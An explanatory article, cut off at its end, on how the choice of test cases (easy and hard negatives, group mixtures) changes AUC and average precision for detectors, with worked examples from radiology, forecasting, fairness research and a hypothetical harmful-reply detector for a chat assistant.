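# How the choice of test cases changes AUC and other ranking metrics for detectors

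## What does AUC measure, and over which cases?

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) measures how well a detector ranks cases. Here, a detector is any classifier that gives each case a score, where a higher score means the case is more likely to be a target, such as a tumour on a scan, a fraudulent phone call, or a chatbot reply that would help somebody do harm. Cases labelled as targets in the test are positives, and all others are negatives. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive from the test set scores higher than a randomly chosen negative from it. A detector that scores every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

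Electrical engineers drew the first ROC curves during the Second World War to judge how well radar detected enemy objects. Psychologists, radiologists and eventually machine-learning researchers adopted the method. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to choose an alarm threshold in advance. But AUC measures how often the detector ranks a positive test case above a negative one, so it depends on the test cases as much as on the detector. Replacing the negatives with others will usually change the AUC, even though the detector stays the same.

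### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A detector in use flags every case that scores at or above a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives flagged. A threshold, together with the TPR and FPR it yields, is an operating point. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so lowering it to catch more positives eventually produces more false alarms.

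Take seven cases. Three are positives, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four are negatives, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. In the table the threshold drops by one case per row. (The last column, precision, comes up further on.)

| Threshold | Case at that score | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
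| 0.7 | negative | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | positive | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | negative | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | positive | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | negative | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | negative | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The ROC curve plots TPR (vertical axis) against FPR (horizontal axis) at every threshold. Here it starts in the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is above every score. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by 1/3 at each positive and moves right by 1/4 at each negative, until it reaches the top-right corner, where the detector flags every case. The area under the curve consists of four strips, one per negative, each 1/4 wide. Their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is ¼ × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

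A detector that guesses flags about the same share of both classes, whatever that share is. Its points on the ROC plot therefore lie along the diagonal, as *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) explains, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5.

### The same number as a count of pairs

The height of each strip is the share of positives that outscore one particular negative. Averaging the heights therefore amounts to comparing every positive with every negative and counting how often the positive wins. The seven cases make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The positive at 0.9 beats all four negatives, the one at 0.6 beats three (it loses to 0.7), and the one at 0.4 beats two. That is 9 wins out of 12, or 0.75 again. In general, with P positives and N negatives,

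$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{P\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(s_i, s_j)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of a positive, $s_j$ is the score of a negative, and $S$ is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the positive scores lower. Statisticians know the quantity as the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and checked it on real ratings. One reader had rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale, from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each of the 51 patients who had disease with each of the 58 who did not gives 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and the two tied in 310. With each tie counted as half, the statistic is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 =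 0.893. The area under the reader's ROC curve, with straight lines between the points, is exactly the same. The equivalence holds for any shape of the score distributions.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write AUC as 1 minus the average FPR, with the threshold set at each positive's score in turn. In the example, none of the four negatives scores above 0.9, one scores above 0.6 and two score above 0.4. The average FPR is then (0 + 0.25 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.25, and AUC is 0.75. Negatives affect AUC only through the FPR, so anything that lowers the average share of negatives that score above a positive raises AUC.

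AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Fawcett gives an example of ten cases in which all six positives score above 0.999 and the highest of the four negatives scores 0.68, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector still flags two of the negatives and gets only 80% of the cases right. AUC therefore doesn't show whether a chosen threshold is good.

### Precision and average precision

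Someone who has to work through the alarms will often care about precision, the share of flagged cases that are positives. Precision is usually paired with recall, which is another name for TPR. As the threshold falls, recall rises steadily while precision moves up and down, as the last column of the table shows.

Average precision condenses the two into one number. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a Python library for machine learning, defines it as

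$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold. Each precision counts in proportion to the rise in recall at that point. Recall rises only when the threshold reaches a positive, so in the example only three rows matter and each has a weight of one third: (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.756. (That this lands so close to the AUC of 0.75 is an accident of these seven scores.) Average precision is the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Joining the points of that curve with straight lines gives a somewhat different area, which according to scikit-learn can be too optimistic.

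Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 on any test set, but the floor that random scores set for average precision varies. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, points out that this floor is the base rate, the share of positives among all cases. In the example the base rate is 3/7, or 0.43. An average precision of 0.30 is no better than guessing if 30% of cases are positive, but very good if 0.3% are. In small test sets the floor is a little higher than the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes the smallest possible test set, with one positive and one negative. The two possible orders have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, so guessing averages 0.75 at a base rate of 0.5.

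### Why AUC is said not to depend on the base rate

In introductions to the subject, a commonly cited merit of ROC curves is that they stay the same when positives become rarer or more common. Fawcett explains that TPR is a ratio within the positives and FPR is a ratio within the negatives, so neither depends on the relative size of the two classes. Precision is calculated from both classes together, so it can change with their relative size.

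If we add a second copy of each negative to the seven cases, there are 24 pairs, and the positive scores higher in 18 of them. AUC is still 0.75, but average precision drops to 0.643. Baygin and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They drew 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated each negative until it appeared 99 times, lowering the base rate from 0.5 to 0.01. AUC was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

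Both demonstrations work because the new negatives are copies of the old ones. The claim that AUC does not depend on the base rate assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays fixed, as Baygin and colleagues state in a table note. In practice, this means the kinds of cases in each class, and their proportions, must stay the same.

An exchange in the journal *Machine Learning* concerned how often the condition holds. Webb and Ting (2005) argued in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance Under Varying Class Distributions* that it is unreasonable to expect ROC analysis to predict performance under a new base rate if a class contains subclasses that grow at different rates, or if the attributes that the detector reads cause the class. Their example was a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he is free.

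Suppose the golfer is free on half of all days, whatever the weather, and a detector of golf days looks only at the weather. It flags every pleasant day, which includes every golf day, so its TPR is 1. Its false alarms are the pleasant days on which he is busy. If half of all days are pleasant, these false alarms make up a third of the days without golf, and the AUC is 0.83. In a wetter season, with one pleasant day in five, golf is rarer and the false alarms make up only a ninth of the days without golf, so the AUC is 0.94. The same detector gets a higher AUC because more of the negatives are rainy days, which it never gets wrong.

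Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the criticism applies mainly to problems like the golf example, where the attributes cause the class. In many other problems, the class causes the attributes. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. An epidemic increases the number of infected patients, but barring a mutation, their symptoms occur in the same proportions as before, so the TPR and FPR stay the same at the new base rate. Fawcett and Flach conceded one complication in detecting mobile-phone fraud. Legitimate users include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and each group has its own calling habits. If one group grows faster than the rest, the rates may change.

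The two sides disagreed about how common the problem is but agreed on its cause. The agreement matters more to anyone assembling a test set, because someone usually chooses the mix of negatives. Adding more negatives in the same mix doesn't change AUC. Adding negatives of one particular kind changes the mix, and AUC then rises if the positives outscore the new negatives more often than they outscore the old ones, and falls if they do so less often.

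### Which cases are in the test?

The evaluated population is the set of cases used to compute a metric, after all sampling and exclusions. Two test sets for the same detector can have very different evaluated populations even when their headline descriptions are identical.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants a detector of harmful replies. Its positive test cases are replies that explain how to make a toxic gas at home. For negatives, it could use harmless replies to recipe questions, such as how long to roast a chicken, or harmless replies to chemistry-safety questions, such as which cleaning products never to mix. A detector that mostly looked for chemical names would have an AUC close to 1 against the recipe replies. The safety replies name the same chemicals and describe the same reactions as the positives, so a detector has to tell a warning from an instruction.

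The recipe replies are easy negatives here because nearly any detector scores them below nearly every positive. The safety replies are hard negatives, which resemble the positives and often receive scores in the same range.

Whether a case belongs in the test depends on what the detector is for, not on how easy the case is. A candidate case is one that could be a positive, or that the detector would have to decide on in use, under a rule fixed without looking at label or score. A non-candidate case is one that the rule leaves out. If the company plans to run its detector only on a chemistry-homework service, recipe replies are non-candidates, and a high AUC that owes much to them is poor evidence about that use. If the detector will read everything the assistant writes, recipe replies are candidates even though they are easy, and a test set without any would misrepresent the job. Non-candidates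 can also be hard. A reply about curing ham with nitrite salt might well get a high score, but it still doesn't belong in a test for the homework service.

The definition's words about label and score matter when someone tries to remove easy negatives by dropping every negative that scores below 0.3. In the seven-case example, this rule drops the negatives at 0.2 and 0.1. The positive then scores higher in 3 of the 6 remaining pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for guessing. A second detector would score the seven cases differently, so the same rule would drop different negatives and the two AUCs would be computed on different populations.

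## How much do easy negatives raise AUC?

Adding easy negatives raises AUC, whereas dropping them lowers it. Suppose eight more negatives, each with a score of 0.05, join the seven cases from the worked example. The three positives and twelve negatives now make 36 pairs. The positive scores higher in all 24 new pairs and in 9 of the old 12, so the AUC rises from 0.75 to 33/36, or 0.917. The detector still gets the same three pairs wrong, but they are now a twelfth of all pairs instead of a quarter.

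### The mixture formula

Let w be the share of negatives that are easy. A share w of the pairs then contains an easy negative, and a share 1 − w contains a hard one. The AUC over all pairs is the average of the AUCs for these two sets of pairs, weighted by their shares:

$$\text{AUC} = (1-w)\,A_{\text{hard}} + w\,A_{\text{easy}}$$

$A_{\text{hard}}$ is the AUC of the positives against the hard negatives alone, and $A_{\text{easy}}$ is their AUC against the easy ones alone. The formula is exact for any split of the negatives into two groups, as long as both AUCs use the same positives. In the enlarged example, the eight new negatives are the easy group and the original four are the rest, so w is 8/12 and the AUC is ⅓ × 0.75 + ⅔ × 1 = 0.917.

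If a detector has an AUC of 0.70 against hard negatives and 1 against easy ones, and nine in ten negatives are easy, its overall AUC is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97. It still misorders three in ten of the pairs that contain a hard negative, though most readers would take an AUC of 0.97 to mean that the detector is excellent.

The formula also accounts for Webb and Ting's golfer example. Rainy days are the easy negatives, and a wetter season raises w from 2/3 to 8/9. Ecologists can also raise w by enlarging the region from which they draw places where a species is absent.

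In *Precision at the indistinguishability threshold*, Sumpter (2023) simulated test sets with 1,000 positives, whose values centred on 10, and 1,000 "difficult" negatives, centred on 5, 7 or 9. He then added 100, 1,000 or 10,000 "easy" negatives centred on 2. Every group had a standard deviation of 2. When the difficult negatives centre on 9, these settings imply an AUC of 0.638 against the difficult negatives alone. By the mixture formula, the AUC over all cases is then 0.671 with 100 easy negatives, 0.818 with 1,000 and 0.965 with 10,000. Sumpter saw a possibility for "cheating" here, since the detector appears to improve while the difficult cases stay as difficult as before.

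In his settings, when the difficult negatives centre on 5, the AUC against them alone is already 0.961, and adding 100 easy negatives raises it to 0.965. The same AUC can therefore come from a test where the detector ranks difficult negatives well or from one where it misorders more than a third of the difficult pairs.

Difficulty can vary continuously. In EFavDB's blog post *Model AUC depends on test set difficulty*, each simulated case has a true value, and the classifier receives that value plus random noise. Cases with a true value above zero are positives, and only the spread of the true values changes between simulations. If a detector ranks cases by the noisy value, its expected AUC works out to 0.97 when the true values spread three times as widely as the noise, 0.70 when they spread half as widely, and 0.50 when they hardly spread at all. With a wide spread, most negatives lie so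 far below zero that noise rarely lifts them above a positive.

### Several kinds of positives and negatives

Test sets usually contain more than two kinds of cases, and positives differ in difficulty too. Let $p_i$ be the share of positives that belong to kind i, $q_j$ the share of negatives that belong to kind j, and $A_{ij}$ the AUC of positives of kind i against negatives of kind j. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\,q_j\,A_{ij}$$

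The weight $p_i q_j$ is the share of all pairs that combine those two kinds. With one kind of positive and two kinds of negatives, this reduces to the mixture formula.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, stated the general form, along with the version that splits only the negatives. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) later proved the general form in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, though they believe their decomposition is the first formal one of its kind. They illustrate it with six cases in two groups. Group 1 has positives scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative scored 0.4. Group 2 has a positive scored 0.6 and negatives scored 0.7 and 0.3.

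| Positives from | Negatives from | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 4/9 | 1 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 2/9 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum is 8/9, or 0.889, even though the detector does no better than guessing within group 2. Pairs within that group are only two ninths of the total, so they can't lower the sum much.

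The formula also applies when no kind of negative is easy. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data, which concern reoffending among people in the US criminal justice system. The positives are people who did not reoffend within two years, and the negatives are people who committed another violent offence. A random positive scored higher than a random Black reoffender in 76.6% of pairs, and higher than a random white reoffender in 64.1%. With the same positives, this model's AUC could be anything from 0.641 to 0.766, depending on the share of each group among the reoffenders in the test.

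### How the ROC curve moves

Adding the eight easy negatives to the seven cases increases the number of strips under the ROC curve from four to twelve, each 1/12 wide. The original four keep their heights but now fill only the left third of the plot. The eight new strips each have height 1 and fill the remaining two thirds.

The same happens whenever the easy negatives score below every positive. At any threshold high enough to leave the easy negatives unflagged, all the false alarms are hard negatives. Adding easy negatives doesn't change the number of false alarms, but it does increase the number of negatives by which we divide:

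$$\text{FPR}_{\text{all}} = (1-w)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{hard}}$$

With w = 0.9 and no easy negatives flagged, every FPR falls to a tenth of its value while the TPR stays the same, so each point on the curve moves left. A threshold that flags 20% of the hard negatives now has an FPR of 2%. If the detector does flag some easy negatives, w times their FPR is added to the total, and the points move less.

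The extra negatives change nothing for the person who handles the alarms. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector in the example finds all three positives and raises two false alarms with or without them. Its precision stays at 0.60, but its FPR falls from 0.50 to 0.17 when they are added. *Precision-recall curves* (2017), an article about medical tests, similarly notes that adding many people without the disease who have low test results may improve the ROC curve significantly without improving sensitivity (the medical term for TPR) or positive predictive value (precision).

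### Differences between detectors shrink

If two detectors both have an AUC of 1 against easy negatives, then by the mixture formula the gap between their overall AUCs is 1 − w times the gap between their AUCs against hard negatives.

| Share of easy negatives (w) | AUC of a detector with 0.70 on hard negatives | AUC of a detector with 0.80 on hard negatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
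| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.97 makes one and a half times as many ranking errors as one with an AUC of 0.98, even though the difference looks negligible. Adding easy negatives doesn't change this ratio, because it shrinks each AUC's distance from 1 by the same factor. Comparing those distances, 0.03 and 0.02, is therefore more informative than comparing 0.97 and 0.98.

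Adding easy negatives to an existing test set shrinks the AUC gap between detectors, but it also shrinks the gap's sampling error, so the added cases don't by themselves make a real difference statistically undetectable. If the size of the test set is fixed, however, each easy negative replaces a hard one. That leaves fewer cases that can distinguish the detectors, so a real difference is harder to detect.

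*Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (2018) compares a new method, GQE, with a simpler baseline at finding the database entries that satisfy a query. For queries that join conditions with "and", it also reports results on hard negatives, which would satisfy the query if "and" became "or". On biomedical data, the baseline's AUC fell from 0.985 with ordinary negatives to 0.731 with hard ones, and GQE's fell from 0.989 to 0.743. The gap between the methods grew from 0.004 to 0.012, and with hard negatives both ranked the negative above the positive in about a quarter of pairs.

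### The order of detectors can reverse

The same comparison showed the opposite effect on Reddit data. GQE led by 0.948 to 0.910 with ordinary negatives but by only 0.645 to 0.643 with hard ones, so almost all of its lead came from negatives that were not hard. When detectors also differ on easy negatives, a large share of them can exaggerate the difference between detectors as well as hide it.

Two hypothetical detectors look for replies in which the chat assistant explains how to make a toxic gas. Detector A responds mainly to step-by-step instructions. It separates harmful replies from chemistry-safety replies fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Recipes are also full of instructions, which limits its AUC against recipe replies to 0.95. Detector B responds mainly to chemical names. Its AUC is 0.99 against recipe replies but only 0.70 against safety replies.

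If half of the negatives are recipes, A leads by 0.875 to 0.845. If nine in ten are recipes, B leads by 0.961 to 0.935. The order changes where A's advantage on hard negatives exactly offsets B's advantage on easy ones:

$$0.10\,(1-w) = 0.04\,w, \qquad w = \frac{0.10}{0.10+0.04} \approx 0.71$$

A small advantage on easy negatives is enough to give a detector the higher AUC if there are many of them. B's lead at w = 0.9 is real for a service where nine in ten harmless replies are recipes, because B orders more pairs correctly there. B would be the wrong choice for the chemistry-homework service.

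*Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023), a benchmark of methods for predicting which points in a network will connect, found that AUC can disagree with metrics that depend on how near the top the true links rank. By those metrics, a method called RA came third on one data set and fifth on another, yet on both it had a lower AUC than a method based only on the shortest path between two points. In some cases a method had a high AUC but scored very low, or even 0, on one of those metrics. The paper attributes the disagreement to the large imbalance between links and non-links, but imbalance alone doesn't change AUC. A likelier cause is that most unlinked pairs are far apart in the network, which makes them easy for almost any method.

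### Recovering the AUC on hard negatives

Papers often give only a pooled AUC, which is the AUC over all cases together. If a paper also reports how many negatives were easy, a reader can turn the mixture formula around:

$$A_{\text{hard}} = \frac{\text{AUC} - w\,A_{\text{easy}}}{1-w}$$

For a pooled AUC of 0.97 with w = 0.9 and an easy-negative AUC of 1, this gives (0.97 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.70. But the division by 1 − w magnifies every mistake in the inputs. Here is what a pooled AUC of 0.97 implies under slightly different assumptions:

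| Assumed share of easy negatives | Assumed AUC on easy negatives | Implied AUC on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Rounding matters too, because a reported AUC of 0.97 could be anything from 0.965 to 0.975, which at w = 0.9 means a hard-negative AUC of 0.65 to 0.75. And if detectors have different AUCs on the easy negatives, as A and B do, applying the same correction to all of them can leave them in the wrong order.

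Even when the easy-negative AUC is unknown, setting it to 1, its maximum, gives the lowest hard-negative AUC compatible with the reported figures. A pooled AUC of 0.97 with w = 0.5 guarantees at least 0.94 against hard negatives. With w = 0.97, the lower bound is zero, so any hard-negative AUC is possible. But a pooled AUC of exactly 1 guarantees a hard-negative AUC of 1 for any w below 1. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out that when the pooled AUC for two groups of patients is 1, every AUC within and between the groups must also be 1.

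Recovery works better when theory supplies one of the two AUCs. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, consider fields such as molecular biology, where an experiment can confirm that a protein has some function but a failed experiment doesn't prove that it lacks it. Researchers there often test a classifier on known positives against unlabelled cases and treat all the unlabelled cases as negatives. Some of those are really positives. A known positive outscores a hidden one half the time on average, so the AUC for those pairs is 0.5, and

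$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \alpha/2}{1-\alpha}$$

where α is the share of positives among the unlabelled cases. If α is 0.2 and the measured AUC is 0.82, the true AUC is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90. This has the same form as the recovery of the hard-negative AUC, with 0.5 in place of the easy-negative AUC. Hidden positives lower the measured AUC of any detector that is better than guessing, whereas easy negatives raise it. Jain and colleagues still need α, which in real use an algorithm has to estimate. They also extend the formula to cases where some of the known positives are mislabelled, and that version requires an estimate of the mislabelled share as well.

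There is no such constant for hard and easy negatives. Anyone with the scores can avoid the problem by computing the AUC on the hard negatives directly.

### Easy positives

Easy positives, which outscore nearly every negative, inflate AUC in the same way. In the chat example, an easy positive might be a reply that gives the whole procedure for making the gas under an explicit title, while a hard positive might give one crucial detail in the middle of an otherwise harmless answer. If a share v of positives is easy and outscores every negative, then AUC = (1 − v) × the AUC of the hard positives + v.

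Adding three positives at 0.95 to the original seven cases gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The positive scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Easy positives push the ROC curve up instead of left. The detector flags all of them before it raises any false alarms, so the curve starts with a vertical jump to v and the rest of it is compressed into the space above v.

The two effects multiply. With both the three easy positives and the eight easy negatives in the test, there are 72 pairs, and the detector still misorders the same three, so the AUC is 0.958. When nine in ten positives and nine in ten negatives are easy, only 1% of pairs have two hard cases. If the AUC for those pairs is 0.70 and the detector orders every other pair correctly, the overall AUC is 0.997.

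### Tracing AUC to slices of the data

If the scores and some features of each case are available, an analyst can find out which kinds of cases raise or lower the AUC. Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022), in *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, show that computing an AUC inside each slice of the data, such as each age group, is not enough. They divide six cases into three slices with AUCs of 1, 0 and 1. The average is 0.67, but the overall AUC is 0.89, because most pairs combine cases from different slices. Changing two scores so that the middle slice also has an AUC of 1 lowers the overall AUC to 0.78.

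Their method gives credit to pairs instead, 1 if a pair is correctly ordered and 0 if it is misordered. The average credit over all pairs that combine two given slices is $A_{ij}$, and the number of misordered pairs shows how much each combination lowers AUC. To find informative slices automatically, Tafvizi and colleagues train a decision tree to predict a pair's credit from the features of its positive and its negative.

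In a test on US census data, where the positives are adults who earn more than $50,000, the overall AUC was 0.88. It was 0.992 when comparing married positives with unmarried negatives who had little capital gain, and 0.43 when comparing positives who had less education and little capital gain with married negatives. An analyst could raise or lower the overall AUC a great deal just by changing how many unmarried people are in the sample.

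The size of a slice matters as much as its AUC. In a set of 1.4 million loans, where the positives are defaults, the model had an AUC near zero for defaulted loans with the best credit grade against repaid loans with the worst. These were 1% of all pairs. Pairs within the middling grade C had a higher AUC, 0.56, but contained four times as many errors because they made up 9% of all pairs.

Tafvizi and colleagues also split credit equally between the two cases in a correctly ordered pair, which gives each case its own average. They used these averages to compare two census models, one with 13 features and an AUC of 0.88, and the other with only age and education and an AUC of 0.79. The smaller model did better among married people younger than 32.5 with more than 8.5 years of education. If the test included enough of these people, the smaller model could have the higher AUC.

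Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, computed AUC on slices chosen in advance. They tested toxic-comment detectors from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on 77,000 artificial sentences that each mention one of 50 identity terms, and computed three AUCs for each term. For "homosexual", an early detector had an AUC of 0.98 when both the toxic and the harmless sentences used the term, and 1.0 when only the toxic ones did. When only the harmless sentences used it, the AUC was 0.43, so more often than not the detector scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it.

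This failure would barely affect a pooled AUC. If the 50 terms are equally common, the pairs in question are about 2% of the total, so an AUC of 0.43 on them lowers the pooled AUC by about 0.011. A later version of the detector raised the AUC on these pairs from 0.43 to 0.91, but under the same assumption, that would have added less than 0.01 to the pooled AUC.

Small slices contain few pairs to compare, so their AUCs are noisy. *SubROC* (2025) searches for subgroups with exceptional AUCs. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, 2026) computes an AUC for each patient from every pair in the data set instead of slicing the data. Pairs count more when both members resemble that patient. Each member's weight is (1 − d)¹⁵, where d is the average difference from that patient across the recorded characteristics, on a scale from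 0 to 1. A person at a distance of 0.1 has a weight of 0.21, and one at 0.2 has a weight of 0.04. If all weights are equal, the result is the ordinary AUC.

Ren and colleagues applied this to PREVENT, a model used in US guidelines to predict cardiovascular disease, with survey data on 17,748 people. They trained a second model to predict the local AUC from a patient's characteristics and split the held-out patients at the median prediction. PREVENT had an AUC of 0.78 in the lower half and 0.88 in the upper half. (The paper gives the 0.78 a confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77, so one of these numbers must be wrong.) Among 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a British health database, the two groups' AUCs were closer, at 0.76 and 0.71.

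A low local AUC can mean that the model is worse for those patients, but Ren and colleagues note that it can also result from the make-up of the data, for instance where the predicted risks vary little. People who resemble each other often have similar risks, so a comparison among them contains few easy negatives.

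## Can AUC be high when no group is ranked well?

AUC can be high even if a detector does no better than guessing within each group of cases. This happens when the detector gives higher scores to groups with a higher share of positives.

Suppose the company with the chat assistant tests a detector on 1,000 replies to accounts with a record of abuse, 60% of them harmful, and 1,000 replies to ordinary accounts, 2% of them harmful. The detector ignores what the replies say. It gives 0.9 to every reply to an account with a record and 0.1 to every other reply. All scores within a group tie, so the AUC there is 0.5. There are 620 positives and 1,380 negatives in total, which make 855,600 pairs:

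| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a record | Accounts with a record | 600 × 400 = 240,000 | 28.1% | 0.5 |
| Accounts with a record | Ordinary accounts | 600 × 980 = 588,000 | 68.7% | 1 |
| Ordinary accounts | Accounts with a record | 20 × 400 = 8,000 | 0.9% | 0 |
| Ordinary accounts | Ordinary accounts | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | 2.3% | 0.5 |

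With ties counted as half, the pooled AUC is (588,000 + 129,800) / 855,600 = 0.839. More than two thirds of the pairs compare a harmful reply from the first group with a harmless one from the second, and the detector uses the account to rank all of these correctly.

The ROC curve is a quicker way to get the same answer. The only useful threshold flags the whole first group, which gives a TPR of 600/620 and an FPR of 400/1,380. The area under a curve with a single corner is ½ × (1 + TPR − FPR). If both groups had the same base rate, TPR and FPR would be equal and the AUC would be 0.5.

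### Within-group and between-group pairs

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pairs by whether their two members share a group:

$$\text{AUC} = \lambda\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs whose positive and negative are in the same group. The equation is the mixture formula with the pairs divided by group instead of by the difficulty of the negative. In the example, λ is 0.303, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.5 and $A_{\text{between}}$ is 588,000/596,000, or 0.987.

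Because λ is small, better ranking within the groups has little effect on the pooled AUC. If the detector used the replies and reached an AUC of 0.70 within each group, while still scoring the first group above the second, the pooled AUC would rise from 0.839 to 0.900. Perfect ranking within both groups would raise it to 0.991. λ usually shrinks further with more groups. With ten groups of equal size and equal base rate, a tenth of the pairs are within groups.

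Bulut examined probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal states) that predict whether the model will answer a maths problem correctly. Each problem is a group. If the test has one attempt per problem, no two cases share a group, so λ is zero and the pooled AUC can't show whether the probe detects anything beyond the problem's difficulty. With many attempts per problem, a probe with a pooled AUC of 0.849 had a within-problem AUC of 0.496.

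Differences between groups can also lower AUC. Suppose another detector orders the replies within each group perfectly but scores every reply to an ordinary account above every reply to an account with a record. It gets all 259,600 within-group pairs right but only 8,000 of the 596,000 pairs that span the two groups, so its pooled AUC is 0.31.

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) calls this sensitivity to the offset between groups the "AUC paradox". In its simulations, a model had the same AUC on each of two data sets but gave higher scores on one. The combined AUC was too high when the higher-scoring set also had sufficiently more cancers than the other, and too low when it had fewer.

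Pooled AUC can misrepresent how well a score ranks cases within groups even when the groups have equal base rates, because an offset between the groups' scores acts as noise. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks perfectly inside each of K groups but puts nearly all of one group above the next. If the groups have equal sizes and base rates, the pooled AUC is ½ + 1/(2K), which is 0.67 for three groups and 0.55 for ten.

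### Two islands where forecasting is impossible

Meteorologists ran into this problem when they pooled forecasts from many places. Thomas Hamill had published an ROC curve that made wind-speed forecasts five days ahead look far better than experience suggested they could be. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) traced results of this kind to differences in climate between the pooled locations.

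Hamill and Juras imagined an ocean planet with two small islands whose weather nobody can predict. Each island's daily maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of α on island 1 and −α on island 2. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Each day's forecast for an island is an ensemble of 100 temperatures drawn at random from that island's climate, independently of the day's weather. The forecast probability is the share of those 100 temperatures that are above zero. They simulated 40,000 days for each island at every value of α.

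A forecaster on either island would expect a skill of zero. The pooled data gave that result at α = 0, but as α increased and the climates moved apart, the ROC skill score (2 × AUC − 1) rose, as did two other common measures of skill. At α = 1, temperatures exceed zero on 84% of days on island 1 and 16% on island 2, and an ensemble of 100 is enough to distinguish the islands almost every time, so the pooled AUC works out to about 0.84. At α = 2 it is about 0.98. At large α, any forecast that reflects the local climate would get a nearly perfect score, so a good forecasting model and a mediocre one would be hard to tell apart.

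Hamill and Juras link this to Simpson's paradox, in which an association in pooled data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. They also quote the statistician William Cochran, who warned in 1954 that combining two-by-two tables is legitimate only if the event can be assumed equally probable in all of them. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a geographical example. Its synthetic map has two subregions, with points scattered evenly within each but more densely in one. Ranking places by their x coordinate gives an AUC of 0.67 over the whole map but 0.48 and 0.51 within the subregions.

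In a second experiment, the event was a temperature above 2. The forecasts for island 1 were again useless, while those for island 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with the temperatures there. As the standard deviation of island 2's temperatures increased from 1 to 3, the pooled skill rose, although the correlation stayed the same. At a standard deviation of 3, the event occurred on 26% of days on island 2 and 2% on island 1, so most of the positives came from the island with good forecasts.

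The remedy that Hamill and Juras propose is to compute an AUC inside each group with its own event frequency and then average the results, weighting each by its number of cases:

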